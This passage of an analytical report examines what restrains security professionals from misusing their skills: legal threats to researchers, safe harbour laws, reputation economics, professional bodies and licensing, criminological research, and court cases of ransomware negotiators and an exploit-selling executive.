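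The interviewees mentioned contract law far more than any other area of law, according to a summary by Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*. The CFAA came next, then the DMCA, defamation, the Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Reforming anti-hacking law would therefore leave the most common worry untouched. The ranking also suggests that much of the pressure comes from companies and their lawyers, who can send a threatening letter without a prosecutor's agreement.

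Some of the researchers had dropped projects, withdrawn talks or avoided whole topics. Others had found flaws and kept them secret out of fear, which the study calls stockpiling. These flaws made them targets for hacking, bribery and coercion. The mysterious buyer mentioned earlier wanted one researcher's stockpile and silence, and the researcher thought hard about the "life-changing money" before refusing. disclose.io reports that three interviewees described such approaches.

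In these cases, the law worked against its usual purpose. If the researcher could have reported the flaw safely, the maker could have fixed it, leaving nothing to sell. The threat of prosecution or a lawsuit kept the flaw valuable and left a decision about public safety to one anxious person's conscience.

Legal trouble also harmed researchers personally. One researcher emailed people to warn them about a security incident, and armed police turned up. Another, threatened over graduate work, became unable to eat. More than one went to prison on convictions that courts later overturned. Hiring a lawyer often helped, and one lawyer said that appearing on a client's behalf was often enough to make a company back off. University lawyers were less reliable, since their job is to protect the university. Researchers who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt safer in industry.

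Park and Thomas chose people who had run into legal risk, so the interviews cannot show how common any of this is. They also cannot show how many flaws nobody looked for. Some interviewees carried on despite the risk, and the most common reason they gave was that the work was a public service.

### Threats from lawyers and threats from criminals

*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports a survey of 90 security researchers and 22 journalists who volunteered after seeing it advertised online. "Dissent Doe" is the pseudonym of the journalist who runs DataBreaches.net. Of the 112 respondents, 77% had received some kind of threat because of their work. People who had been threatened were probably more likely to respond, so the true figure is likely lower.

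The survey seems to give two figures for legal threats, half of respondents and 69%. Both could describe the same 59 people, who would be 53% of all respondents and 69% of the 86 who had received any kind of threat. Only about five of the 59 reported a lawsuit, which matches Park and Albert's view that companies threaten far more often than they sue.

Of the researchers who received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work. Threats from criminals, some of them death threats, were even less effective, and 85% of the researchers who received them changed nothing. The difference may be because many recipients did not believe the criminals. A letter from a law firm is easier to believe, and some employers gave in to one on a researcher's behalf.

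Counting retractions misses work that people never started. Among respondents, 44% said that fear of threats, including threats they had never received, had affected what they researched or reported. The question covered threats from criminals as well as lawyers, so legal risk accounts for only part of that figure.

### Promises not to prosecute

Governments have tried to separate researchers from criminals by offering safe harbours, which are promises in law or policy not to pursue people who act in good faith and follow stated rules. The best-known American example is a May 2022 policy in which the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, meaning work to find or fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. A person who finds a flaw and then demands money from the owner does not qualify.

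This policy would not have helped DeMercurio and Wynn, who were charged under Iowa law. It also does not stop companies from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. The DMCA's exemption for security research is temporary too. Park and Thomas's interviewees knew this, and many doubted that the improvements would last.

Portugal went further and changed its law. Since December 2025, researchers there can escape punishment for unauthorised access if they were only looking for flaws, did no more than was necessary to find them, and reported them at once to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. Within ten days of the fix, they must delete any data they obtained. Phishing, password theft and attempts to overload a system remain forbidden. Researchers also may not seek money beyond their normal professional pay, which could be a problem for those hoping for a large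 bounty.

A national safe harbour also protects researchers only from that country's law. Park and Albert warn that research may break American law if it affects people or equipment in the United States, wherever the researcher is. A Portuguese researcher who probes an American company's server may therefore be protected at home but face legal risk on a trip to New York. Germany still has no equivalent protection. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), which the country's informatics society published in August, calls for one.

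In late 2025 the British government promised to revise the Computer Misuse Act, but it has not yet done so. On 9 December 2026 it announced a statutory defence, a justification written into the Act that a defendant could rely on in court. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action* (2026) says this will let security companies test organisations' defences "without fear of prosecution". But Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) reports that the plan does not specify who would qualify or under what conditions.

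Under an earlier version of the proposal, the defence would have covered only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026), citing press reports from May. They could have scanned internet-facing systems, but would have had to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before they could confirm that it was real. The nationality and accreditation rules would have excluded most students, hobbyists and foreign researchers, who are least likely to have an employer's lawyer to defend them.

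## What do reputation, professional codes and personal ethics add?

A client that suspects a tester of dishonesty can stop hiring them without proving anything in court. Testers earn their living by getting permission to enter other people's systems, so losing clients' trust could cost them more than a fine would. The size of the loss depends on how many more years they expect to work and whether anyone hears what they did.

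### When honesty pays

Game theorists model this as a repeated game, in which the same people, or people who talk to each other, deal with one another many times. A tester who steals from a client gains once. If the news gets out, the tester earns less in every later year. Reputation alone is enough to keep the tester honest when

G < q × (W − V) × (d + d^2 + … + d^T)

- G is the one-time gain from the betrayal.
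- q is the chance that future clients or employers learn of it.
- W is the yearly income from trusted work, and V is what the person could earn once that trust has gone.
- d is what a dollar next year is worth to the person compared with a dollar today. It lies between 0 and 1.
- T is the number of working years left.

The right side is the future income the tester puts at risk. Unlike Becker's condition, it does not include a fine or prison sentence, and it also leaves out guilt.

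In an invented example, a tester with 20 working years left earns $100,000 a year and could earn $60,000 in IT work that needs no special trust. If clients heard about a theft, the tester would lose the $40,000 difference every year. The tester values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, so losing $40,000 a year for 20 years is equivalent to losing about 7.9 × $40,000, or $316,000, now. There is an even chance that clients would hear, so the expected loss is about $158,000. That is far more than the tester would gain by stealing a medical record to sell for $10,000, but far less than the gain from stealing something worth $1 million.

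The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Tester's situation | Changed assumption | Largest gain that reputation outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-career | None | $158,000 |
| Able to start again under a new name | Full income returns after three years | $49,000 |
| Close to retirement | Two working years left | $34,000 |
| Deep in debt | A dollar next year is worth 50 cents today | $20,000 |
| Able to hide the theft | 5% chance that clients hear of it | $16,000 |

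The table assumes that clients trust the tester until misconduct is discovered, even near retirement. In theory, if both sides knew which job was the last, the client would expect a theft on it and would not offer it. The job before it would then become the last, and the same reasoning would rule out every job back to the first. Careers do not collapse like this, partly because nobody knows exactly when they will end. The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom and colleagues gave another reason in 1982. If clients believe that a few people are honest on principle, dishonest people gain by behaving just like them until late in their careers. A few people with real scruples can therefore lead others to behave honestly, though clients cannot tell the two groups apart until the dishonest ones steal.

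Gaia, Sanders and colleagues (2022), in *The Interaction of Dark Traits with the Perceptions of Apprehension*, asked 303 management students to imagine being a hospital technical support worker who has a mortgage and private school fees to pay and will be laid off next month because of the pandemic. The case is much like Amo and colleagues' one about the famous patient. Of the students, 201 (66%) named a price for handing over the information. One sentence in the paper gives 46%, but the paper's counts support 66%. In Amo and colleagues' version, where the worker had debts but kept the job, 58% named a price. The difference is in the direction the inequality predicts, but the two groups answered different questions in different surveys, so the layoff may not explain it. Students who thought they were more likely to be caught also asked for more money, with a modest correlation of 0.32.

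Reputation probably fails to deter theft most often because the theft stays secret, and employers contribute to that secrecy. Gaia and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations leave 70% of insider attacks unreported because they fear lawsuits, want to protect people's privacy or worry about their own reputation. If the mid-career tester's employer dismissed thieves quietly 70% of the time, leaving their reputations intact, the largest theft that the risk to reputation could outweigh would fall from $158,000 to about $47,000.

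Starting again under a new name is harder for employees, whose degrees, references and tax records carry their legal names. It is easier for bounty hunters and exploit sellers who work under a handle, and easiest for criminals.

### Removing people who break the rules

Professional bodies could in principle make up for employers' silence, since they have written standards and a procedure for removing members who break them. ISC2, which certifies security workers, is one of the largest. Its *2024 Annual Report* lists 262,874 members and associates at the end of that year, up from 161,746 in 2020. The 2024 total is less than 5% of the estimated 5.5 million security workers worldwide, and some members work in other jobs.

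The four rules, or canons, of ISC2's Code of Ethics require members to protect society and its infrastructure, act honourably and legally, serve their employers and clients competently, and advance the profession. A panel of peers can recommend action against anyone who knowingly breaks a canon, and ISC2 may revoke that person's certification. Members must report any breach they see, and staying silent may itself be a breach.

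The complaint procedure makes reporting difficult. According to *Sec Ops and Administration*, a set of exam notes that reproduces the procedure, the board does not "expect, invite, solicit, or encourage" complaints. A complainant must swear an affidavit that names the canon and lays out the evidence. The ethics committee has no investigators and cannot compel anyone to testify, so it considers only what people send. The accused has 30 days to answer, also under oath. If the committee cannot settle a dispute about the facts, it gives the accused the benefit of the doubt. When it finds a breach, it recommends the mildest action consistent with its findings, and the board makes the final decision.

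The procedure also limits who may complain, as Brian Martin's chart *Can I File a Formal Complaint With the (ISC)²?* (2011) shows. Anyone may complain that a member harmed society or broke the law, but only an employer or client may complain about poor service, and only a professional bound by a code of ethics may complain about damage to the profession. ISC2 also requires complainants to claim that the behaviour injured them. A tester who notices a colleague copying a client's files has a duty to report it but, on a strict reading of these rules, might not be allowed to file a complaint. ISACA, which certifies auditors and security managers, by contrast lets anyone who witnesses a violation of its *Code of Professional Ethics* report it, and a report can lead to an investigation.

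CREST, which accredits security testing firms and certifies individual testers, has more power to investigate. Its *Complaints Handling Process (Individuals)* (2025) allows it to demand evidence and interview staff at a member firm. CREST first asks both sides to agree to the process, then sends the accused a provisional view and considers the reply. It may ask outside experts, whom all sides must accept, to review the outcome. It can revoke an individual's qualification, and under its separate process for companies it can suspend or remove a firm. Individuals and firms can both appeal to its International Council. If a court case is under way, CREST will probably wait for it to finish, so a tester facing trial for hacking a client might keep the qualification for years.

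CREST promises not to share what it learns with third parties. Even its councils hear the details only if it proposes to revoke a qualification or remove a firm, or becomes involved in legal action, and their members must sign a non-disclosure agreement. It may tell other "appropriate third parties" about a revocation, but can ask them to sign one too. This secrecy protects innocent people from damaging accusations, which matters in a job that depends on trust. But the tester's next client may never hear of the case, which reduces the expected loss in the inequality above in proportion to that chance.

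One case became public because someone had uploaded hundreds of files online. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*, 25 of them contained material related to CREST's exams, including notes that candidates had written from memory. CREST concluded that some staff and candidates at NCC Group, a large British security company, had broken its code of conduct and their non-disclosure agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. It held the company responsible as their employer. NCC Group (2021) accepted CREST's requirements, and emphasised that the investigation had found no evidence that the company knew about the conduct or that any of its candidates gained an unfair advantage. The breaches did not involve attacks on clients.

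Nobody outside ISC2 and CREST seems to know how often they expel anyone, so it is unclear whether their members behave well or few people complain. Some other bodies publish more. The Chartered Institute for Securities & Investment (CISI), a professional body for people in finance, reports in *Maintaining Professionalism* that a panel reviewed 34 disciplinary cases in 2025/26 and sent seven to a hearing. It also names some members and describes what they did. Britain's accreditation service updates a public list of *Organisations under sanction* (2026) every week.

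In 79% of the CISI's disciplinary cases, an employer had already disciplined the member. A professional body rarely catches a wrongdoer by itself, so if security employers prefer to dismiss people quietly, its committee will have few cases to consider.

### What a licence would change

Doctors and lawyers have more to lose from expulsion. In most countries a doctor needs a licence to practise, and practising without one is an offence. Losing one professional standing can also lead to losing another. The Civil Mediation Council's *Complaint Investigation* records that the council removed a mediator after a tribunal had struck him off the roll of solicitors for reasons including dishonesty. Police officers in some American states need certification too. The Washington State Criminal Justice Training Commission (2025) recorded 67 revocations in 2024. Only four followed a hearing, while 37 officers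 surrendered their certification and 25 lost it by default.

In most countries, security professionals need no licence, so an expelled ISC2 member can immediately go back to testing systems for any client who agrees. A compulsory licence would make betrayal less attractive in several ways. It would lower V, because the offender would have to leave the field. A public register would raise q, and identity checks would make it harder to return under another name.

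A few governments do license testing firms. Singapore has enforced its scheme under the Cybersecurity Act 2018 since April 2022. Anyone who sells penetration tests or security monitoring there needs a licence, and the regulator checks whether applicants are "fit and proper", taking into account any convictions for dishonesty. Selling these services without a licence is punishable by a fine of up to 50,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison, or both. Malaysia's Cyber Security Act 2024 requires a licence for the same two services, with a maximum of ten years in prison for selling them without one. Ghana licenses firms under a 2020 law and has also accredited individual professionals since 2023.

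These laws control who may sell security services. They do not stop an unlicensed person from learning to attack, and a licensed tester who steals from strangers risks the licence only if somebody finds out. A strict background check for a licence might also have kept some of the hackers who became professionals in the 1990s out of lawful work, because many of them had taught themselves by hacking without permission.

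Elsewhere, government contracts work as a partial licence. The US Department of Defense accepts all of ISC2's certifications for military, civilian and contractor security roles, so someone who loses one could lose a job there. In Britain, according to the Wikipedia article *UK Cyber Security Council*, the council announced in 2024 that the NCSC would require accredited providers to hold a professional title to serve government clients. The UK Cyber Security Council (2025), which awards the titles, added 386 people to its register in a year, up from 231 the year before but still a small number for a country with a large security industry.

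Governments also use security clearances, which are official decisions that a person may handle secrets. American investigators look at criminal records, foreign contacts and debts. Debt affects the comparison in the table because a tester who needs money now cares less about next year's income. An ordinary background check before hiring is narrower and usually looks for convictions. ISC2's ethics committee also reviews exam candidates whose backgrounds raise concerns. These checks depend on the past, so they miss people who have not yet offended and people whose employers kept their misconduct quiet.

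In February 2026, ISC2 launched a new code for all security practitioners, certified or not, with input from nearly 1,400 professionals (ISC2, 2026). It compared the code to those in accounting, healthcare and law. ISC2 offers the code mainly as a resource, along with fictional cases for discussion that have no single right answer. Many of the other professions can take away a licence, but ISC2 has no authority over people who never joined, so the code can influence them only through persuasion.

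### Friends, ties and excuses

Social learning theory in criminology grew out of the work of Edwin Sutherland and Ronald Akers. It holds that people learn crime from others by picking up methods, copying behaviour, absorbing attitudes and noticing what earns approval. On this view, a young hacker who spends time with thieves will tend to become a thief, while one who joins a good testing team will learn to ask for permission.

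Social bond theory tries to explain why most people do not offend. Travis Hirschi argued in 1969 that the temptation to offend is common, but that most people resist it because of their attachment to other people, commitment to a career or education, involvement in lawful activities, and belief in the rules. Commitment is close to what economists call opportunity cost. The Dutch police data are consistent with the role of attachment, since suspects living with a partner and child had lower odds of cybercrime.

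Most offenders also think of themselves as decent people. Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued in 1957 that they manage this through techniques of neutralisation, which are excuses that make an offence feel acceptable without rejecting the rule itself. They described five, and each has an obvious version for hackers:

- *Denying responsibility.* The offender only ran a tool that someone else supplied.
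- *Denying the injury.* Nobody lost anything, or an insurer will pay.
- *Denying the victim.* A company with such careless security deserved it.
- *Condemning the accusers.* Manufacturers ignore reports, and governments hack people too.
- *Appealing to higher loyalties.* The attack helped a friend, a cause or a country.

Booter users who believed that their attacks did little harm were denying the injury, and the British adverts may have worked by making that denial harder. Professional training should weaken some of these excuses too. A tester who signs a scope before every job cannot easily claim not to know what is allowed, and one who has cleaned up after a break-in knows who suffers. But the job also gives testers excuses, because they know better than almost anyone how careless some companies are.

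If people learn crime from their friends, offenders should have friends who offend. *Do cyber-birds flock together?* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and Van Gelder, 2021) tested this using data from 344 Dutch adults whom the police had suspected of cybercrime or other crimes between 2000 and 2013. They described 1,131 of their closest contacts, mostly friends and relatives, and said whether each contact had offended in the past year and whether that contact approved of offending. Offenders resembled their contacts, but less strongly for cybercrime than for traditional crime.

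The researchers suggest that hackers can learn from the internet without help from friends, and that friends cannot see what happens on a screen. The second point also matters for the profession, because colleagues cannot disapprove of something they never notice. But the study asked about close personal contacts, so it would have missed most of the influence of people met on a forum. Participation was also low, at 29% of the cybercrime suspects invited and 16% of the others.

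### Students who hack and help

Friends may behave alike because they influence each other or because people choose friends who already behave like them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to observe both friendships and offences more than once. Weulen Kranenbarg, Van der Toolen and Weerman (2022), in *Understanding cybercriminal behaviour among young people*, did this at 12 Dutch schools and colleges that taught IT. In autumn 2019, 892 students aged 12 to 25 answered questions about their own offences and named their school friends. Early in 2020, 807 students answered, 724 of them for the second time. A third round in June 2020 reached only 318, because the pandemic had closed classrooms, and the researchers left it out of the friendship analysis.

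In the first round, 51% of the students admitted to at least one computer-dependent offence in the previous three months, and in the second, 45% did. These are offences that can't be committed without a computer, and many were trivial. Around a quarter of the students had gained access somewhere by guessing or peeking at a password. But between 12% and 16% said they had used an exploit, which is closer to what a professional attacker does.

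The researchers then used a simulation to estimate which tendencies best explained how friendships and offences changed between the two rounds, allowing for ordinary patterns such as making friends with classmates and friends of friends. They found no clear sign that students adopted their school friends' level of cybercrime, or chose friends who offended as much as they did. This does not show that friends have no influence, because the study could have missed even a substantial effect. For online offences with an offline equivalent, such as fraud, the estimated tendency to choose similar friends was 0.64, with a standard error of 0.56. Researchers usually treat an estimate as more than chance only if it is at least about twice its standard error. The two rounds were also only a few months apart.

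In about half of cases, students did not know about a school friend's cybercrime. Their own offending matched what they believed about their friends more closely than what the friends reported. Students may copy behaviour they only imagine, or offenders may assume that everyone else does the same. Either explanation casts some doubt on the adult study, because it relied on suspects' descriptions of their contacts' behaviour.

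VU Amsterdam's *ICT students exhibit both positive and negative online behaviour* (2022) reports that students who offended were also more likely to use their skills to help others, for example by solving people's IT problems or reporting vulnerabilities. Some experts the researchers consulted thought these students were simply interested in everything online and did not always know when they had crossed a line. Low self-control, signs of computer addiction and, perhaps surprisingly, good social skills were also linked to offending.

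Britain's National Crime Agency debriefed young offenders and people on the fringes of crime for its 2017 report *Pathways into Cyber Crime*. Completing a challenge and impressing others online often mattered more to them than money. Reputation gave them a reason to offend, because the people they wanted to impress admired successful attacks. The report recommended positive opportunities and role models, which would give young hackers a different audience.

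The Dutch scheme Hack_Right applies this idea to young first-time offenders, who can make amends, learn where the legal limits are and meet people who do similar work lawfully. Early evaluation focused on how the scheme was designed and run and covered few participants, so it cannot show whether they reoffended less than similar young people who went through the ordinary courts. Many would have stopped anyway, since older students in the Dutch study offended less than younger ones.

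### Do manipulative people choose this work?

Researchers at the University at Buffalo have asked whether white hats have better characters to begin with. They used a questionnaire on the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism (manipulating others), narcissism (craving attention) and psychopathy (lacking remorse). People can score high on these traits without having a disorder. *Inside the mind of a hacker* (Manne, 2020) reports that a survey of 439 students linked interest in white hat hacking to narcissism, black hat hacking to thrill-seeking, and grey hat hacking to opposing authority. The university's main message was that hackers of every kind tend to be manipulative and insensitive.

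Gaia and colleagues' 2022 survey of 303 students did not replicate the narcissism finding. Machiavellianism, psychopathy and thrill-seeking predicted interest in white hat hacking, but narcissism did not. Together the traits accounted for about 29% of the variation in that interest and less than 10% of the variation in how likely students thought they were to be caught.

How the researchers measured interest in white hat hacking probably explains much of the link. Students rated statements about wanting to, for example, use manipulative emails to obtain private information or trick people with a fake website. As in Amo and colleagues' study, they could assume they would not be prosecuted, but the questions did not mention the target's consent. People who say they tend to manipulate others will be more willing to agree with such statements. A question about writing a report that helps a hospital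 repair its website might have attracted different students.

Like Amo and colleagues, Gaia and colleagues found that interest in white hat hacking strongly predicted interest in criminal hacking. They concluded that a white hat might "drift toward the dark side", but they surveyed each student only once, so they could not observe anyone drifting.

The only figures on working professionals in the Buffalo papers come from another team's study of 72 cybersecurity specialists, which Gaia and colleagues cite. It found the specialists more open, assertive, extraverted and adventurous, traits that don't suggest malice. Research on offenders doesn't make up for this lack of data. Bada and Nurse (2021), in *Profiling the Cybercriminal*, reviewed 39 studies of cybercriminals, found that only 22 used new data, and listed personality among the subjects that need more research.

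It remains unclear whether the profession selects people of good character or shapes them. If it selects them, future security workers should be more honest than their classmates before their first job. The Dutch and Buffalo students showed no sign of this, although nobody knows which of them went on to work in security. If the profession shapes them, people should change after joining, but no study has followed anyone long enough to check. Surveying professionals would not settle the question, because a refusal could come from honesty, caution or a wish to look respectable, as it could for the medical residents in Gaia and colleagues' earlier pilot.

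A simpler explanation that fits the student evidence at least as well is that the same curiosity and taste for risk can lead to a crime or a job, depending on who offers the next challenge and whether it comes with permission. Manne quotes the lead Buffalo researcher suggesting that employers could use personality traits to judge which staff are security threats, though she advises caution. An employer who screened applicants for these traits would probably turn away many people who enjoy the work, with little reason to think they were the most likely to steal.

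## Why do some trusted professionals attack anyway?

Between October 2025 and April 2026, four men who had worked in computer security pleaded guilty in American courts to crimes against companies. Three had worked for firms that help ransomware victims, and the fourth ran a company that makes exploits for governments. All four had careers to lose, and they or their lawyers gave different reasons for their crimes. Law enforcement seems to have found out before their employers did.

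### A negotiator working for both sides

A company hit by ransomware may hire a negotiator to bargain with the criminals. Angelo Martino did this job at DigitalMint, an American firm. He had worked in security since at least 2015 and was already committing crimes when the firm hired him in 2022, according to CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*.

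Some of Martino's clients were victims of BlackCat, a ransomware gang also known as ALPHV. Its administrators, like Conti's, typically kept 20% of each ransom and left the rest to the affiliate. The gang gave every victim a private page on its site with a chat window for negotiating, and DigitalMint and its client normally received copies of what Martino wrote there.

The same page had a second chat that only Martino and the gang could open, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Factual Proffer* (2026), a statement of facts that Martino accepted when he pleaded guilty. From April 2023, he used this chat and a messaging program called Tox to tell the gang how much his clients' insurance would cover and how the clients planned to negotiate. The gang paid him a share of the ransoms.

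A BlackCat affiliate attacked one of these clients, a hospitality company, in September 2023. In the hidden chat, Martino told the gang to search the files it had stolen for the company's insurance policy. He said the insurer was approving only small amounts and advised the gang to keep refusing his offers until he found out the most the insurer would pay. In the open chat, he wrote that $17 million would put the company out of business and offered $1 million. The gang replied much as he had suggested in the hidden chat: "we know how much you can pay. Contact your insurance." The company eventually paid about $16.5 million.

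Four other clients paid $26.8 million, $25.7 million, $6.1 million and $213,000. The largest payment came from a nonprofit. Nobody can say how much of the $75.3 million total resulted from Martino's leaks, because these victims might have paid large sums even with an honest negotiator.

Martino also carried out attacks himself. In May 2023 he obtained an affiliate account and shared it with Kevin Martin, who also became a negotiator at DigitalMint, and Ryan Goldberg, an incident response manager at the security firm Sygnia. They attacked five American companies, none of them DigitalMint clients. A medical device company in Florida paid about $1.27 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Indictment* (2025), the three had first demanded about $10 million from it, but the facts Martino agreed to put the demand at $1.38 million, which may have been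 a later offer. The other four paid nothing after demands of $5 million from a doctor's office, $1 million from an engineering company, $300,000 from a drone maker and an unstated sum from a pharmaceutical company.

After the administrators took their 20%, the three men had about $1.02 million to divide, or $340,000 each if split equally. Goldberg told the FBI that his share was $200,000, according to CyberScoop's *Prosecutors allege incident response pros used ALPHV/BlackCat*. Laundering costs might explain the gap, or he might have understated the amount.

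Martino made millions of dollars from the two schemes. He bought two houses, a boat and a food truck, and law enforcement seized $10 million of his assets. His share of the one successful attack was probably a few hundred thousand dollars, so nearly all the rest must have come from selling clients' secrets. He made far more from his position of trust than from his ability to attack a network.

In July 2026 a judge sentenced Martino to 70 months in prison. Martin and Goldberg had already received 48 months each. The Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* dates their sentencing to 30 April 2026, but its July release, *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, gives 1 May. The April date is probably right, because the department issued the first release that day.

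### An executive with access to everything

Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, builds exploits and sells them only to the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, had been stealing from the company for two and a half years when he became its general manager in October 2024.

In April 2022 Williams opened an encrypted email account under the name "John Taylor" and contacted Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker whose customers include the Russian government. Over three years he signed a separate contract for each of eight tools. According to *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, an article on the journalist Kim Zetter's news site Zero Day, the broker paid part of the price once it had confirmed that a tool worked, and promised more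 if the tool kept working. Williams could earn extra by supplying updates after a software maker fixed the flaw. These terms protected the broker from paying in full for an exploit that soon became useless, and gave Williams a reason to keep working with the broker.

Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, so an outsider could not easily reach it. Williams copied the code onto a portable drive in Washington and Sydney, moved it to his own computer and removed anything that identified him or the company.

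In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of Trenchant's code. It opened an internal inquiry and put Williams in charge of the person conducting it. The inquiry found no breach of the network, though it did find that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. Early in 2025 Williams suspended a developer in London, telling him the company suspected him of working for another firm. Trenchant then dismissed him. The developer learned from colleagues that the company suspected him of stealing exploits, which he denies. It is not clear whether Williams tried to frame him, but prosecutors say Williams stood by while someone else took the blame.

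Williams sold the eighth tool in June 2025, days before a voluntary interview with the FBI. In the interview he told agents how an insider could copy code from the isolated network without setting off an alert, which was the method he had used. In August the agents showed him payment receipts, copies of his contracts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison, less than the nine years prosecutors had asked for.

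Reports of the case mention several sums of money, which measure different things:

- *About $1.3 million* is what prosecutors say Operation Zero paid Williams, as CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* reports.
- *More than $4 million* is what his eight contracts promised if every later payment had come through.
- *About $35 million* is an estimate of what the thefts cost Trenchant. Williams gave the FBI this figure himself, for only two of the eight tools, and his lawyer complained that the defence had too little chance to question the company's claims about its losses.

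### What Williams's lawyers said

Williams had no ordinary need for the money. Prosecutors calculated that Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million during the years of the thefts, including over $775,000 in 2024. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* draws on letters he and his family sent to the court. He wrote that he had suffered from anxiety and depression since early 2020. His wife described burnout and said he ignored her suggestions to step back from work. His brother said Williams felt financial pressure as the family's only earner.

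Prosecutors replied that any money trouble came from his taste for luxury. He spent more than $718,000 on holidays and put $300,000 towards a house in Washington that cost about $1.5 million. His lawyer said he spent the money to make up for the time that work had kept him from his family.

The family wanted a shorter sentence and the prosecutors a longer one, so neither account is neutral. Both could be true, since a man can be overspending and depressed at the same time. Williams accepted that his illness, which began about two years before the first sale, had not caused his crimes. It may have clouded his judgement, as he suggested, but it cannot explain why he chose to deal with his problems in this way.

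His lawyer also argued that Williams had sold only the products he thought "least likely to create harm". This is partly a denial of injury, one of the types of excuse Sykes and Matza described among offenders. The lawyer added that the tools were unclassified commercial products, and that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew or intended that they would reach the Russian government. But Williams had no control over who used the tools once a broker had them. He discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to Operation Zero, and he went on to sell at least one more tool. Prosecutors said the tools could have given a buyer access to millions of devices.

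### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out Martin, because much less has come out about his reasons.

| | Martino | Goldberg | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Prosecutors blamed greed | Told the FBI he wanted to get out of debt | Very high pay, though his brother described financial pressure |
| What he exploited | Clients' insurance limits and negotiating plans, as well as attack skills | Attack skills | Access to all of his employer's code |
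| Partners | The gang, Martin and Goldberg | Martino and Martin | A foreign buyer, but no known accomplice at work |
| Time from first dated offence to FBI action | About 2 years | About 2 years | About 3 years and 4 months |
| How the case came to light | Reportedly through the police action against BlackCat | FBI interview and seizure of his devices | Stolen code in a foreign broker's hands |

Both cases came to light through the buyers. According to Thaler (2026), in *DigitalMint negotiator charged with running BlackCat attacks and corrupting negotiations*, sources told a trade publication that the disruption of BlackCat by American authorities in December 2023 first revealed Martino's collusion. DigitalMint says it knew nothing until the Justice Department contacted it in April 2025. Even if they hid their tracks at work, neither man could control whether his buyers left records.

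Becker's model can roughly explain why someone might have thought such crimes worthwhile. Suppose conviction would cost Williams the $1.3 million and 87 months of salary, which is about $5.6 million at his 2024 rate. He would then gain on average if the chance of conviction were below about 19%, since 1.3 ÷ (1.3 + 5.6) ≈ 0.19. For Goldberg, with $200,000 to gain and four years of the median American analyst's salary to lose, the limit would be about 28%. These limits are too high because they leave out fines, the misery of prison and the effect on later earnings. Neither man knew his sentence in advance. But a person who put the chance of conviction at 1% or 2% would have expected to gain even if the punishment were several times worse.

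Williams's last sale is harder to explain this way, because he knew the FBI was investigating. Perhaps he reasoned that the first seven sales had already exposed him to a long sentence, so an eighth would add little to it and bring in another $500,000. Or he may have believed he could still steer suspicion elsewhere.

### How unusual are these offenders?

Research on other people who commit computer crimes at work gives some idea of how typical these men are. Hutchings and Collier's *Inside out* compares 149 people accused of offending in the course of their work, or soon after leaving a job, with 486 accused of offending elsewhere. The cases come from a database of British arrests and prosecutions from 2010 to 2018, compiled from news reports and police press releases.

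| | At work | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 37.1 | 30.5 |
| Women | 34% | 14% |
| Offence needed technical skill | 13% | 56% |
| Acted with others | 44% | 79% |
| Crime crossed a border | 2% | 32% |
| Received an immediate prison sentence, if sentenced | 40% | 68% |

Most of the workplace offenders misused access they already had, typically to look up confidential records. Martino's leaks fit this pattern, and so does Williams's copying, though he also needed expertise to keep the exploits working for his buyer. Williams was 39 at sentencing, close to the average age for workplace offenders, and had no known accomplice at Trenchant, but he differed greatly from them in selling abroad.

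The ransomware attacks look more like the crimes in the right-hand column. They took technical skill, and the three men worked together and shared the money. But the men were between 36 and 41 when they were sentenced, older than most offenders outside the workplace. Security professionals may be unusual because they can commit both kinds of crime, as Martino did in the same year. The study cannot test this because it does not separate security workers from other staff, and about a third of its workplace offenders worked for the police.

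Hutchings and Collier explain the differences partly through strain theory, which holds that people turn to crime when they cannot reach goals such as money or status lawfully. They suggest that workplace offenders respond to pressures such as debt or dissatisfaction at work when they have an opportunity. Goldberg's debt and Williams's burnout would fit this explanation. The database doesn't measure strain, so they inferred it from the kinds of people and offences they saw. Many indebted or exhausted employees also have opportunities to steal and don't take them.

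All of this evidence comes from people who were caught, and employers influence who gets caught. Hutchings and Collier cite a Swiss survey in which only 29.3% of commercial firms and 9.5% of financial firms reported employees' crimes to the police. Some firms did not report because they had dismissed the employee or because the employee had repaid the damage.

People who offend repeatedly are also more likely to be caught. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each sale of stolen code carries a 5% chance of exposure. About five of every 100 insiders who sell once would be caught, compared with about 34 of every 100 who sell eight times (1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 0.34). If the two groups were the same size, court records would contain nearly seven repeat sellers for every one-time seller. Long schemes and conspicuous spending may therefore be more common among convicted insiders than among all insiders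 who offend.

### Which restraints failed

High pay did not restrain Williams, whose spending grew with his income. It may have restrained Goldberg less than his job title would lead one to expect, if debts were taking much of what he earned. Prosecutors said Martino acted out of greed, and his messages to the gang contain no hint of hardship.

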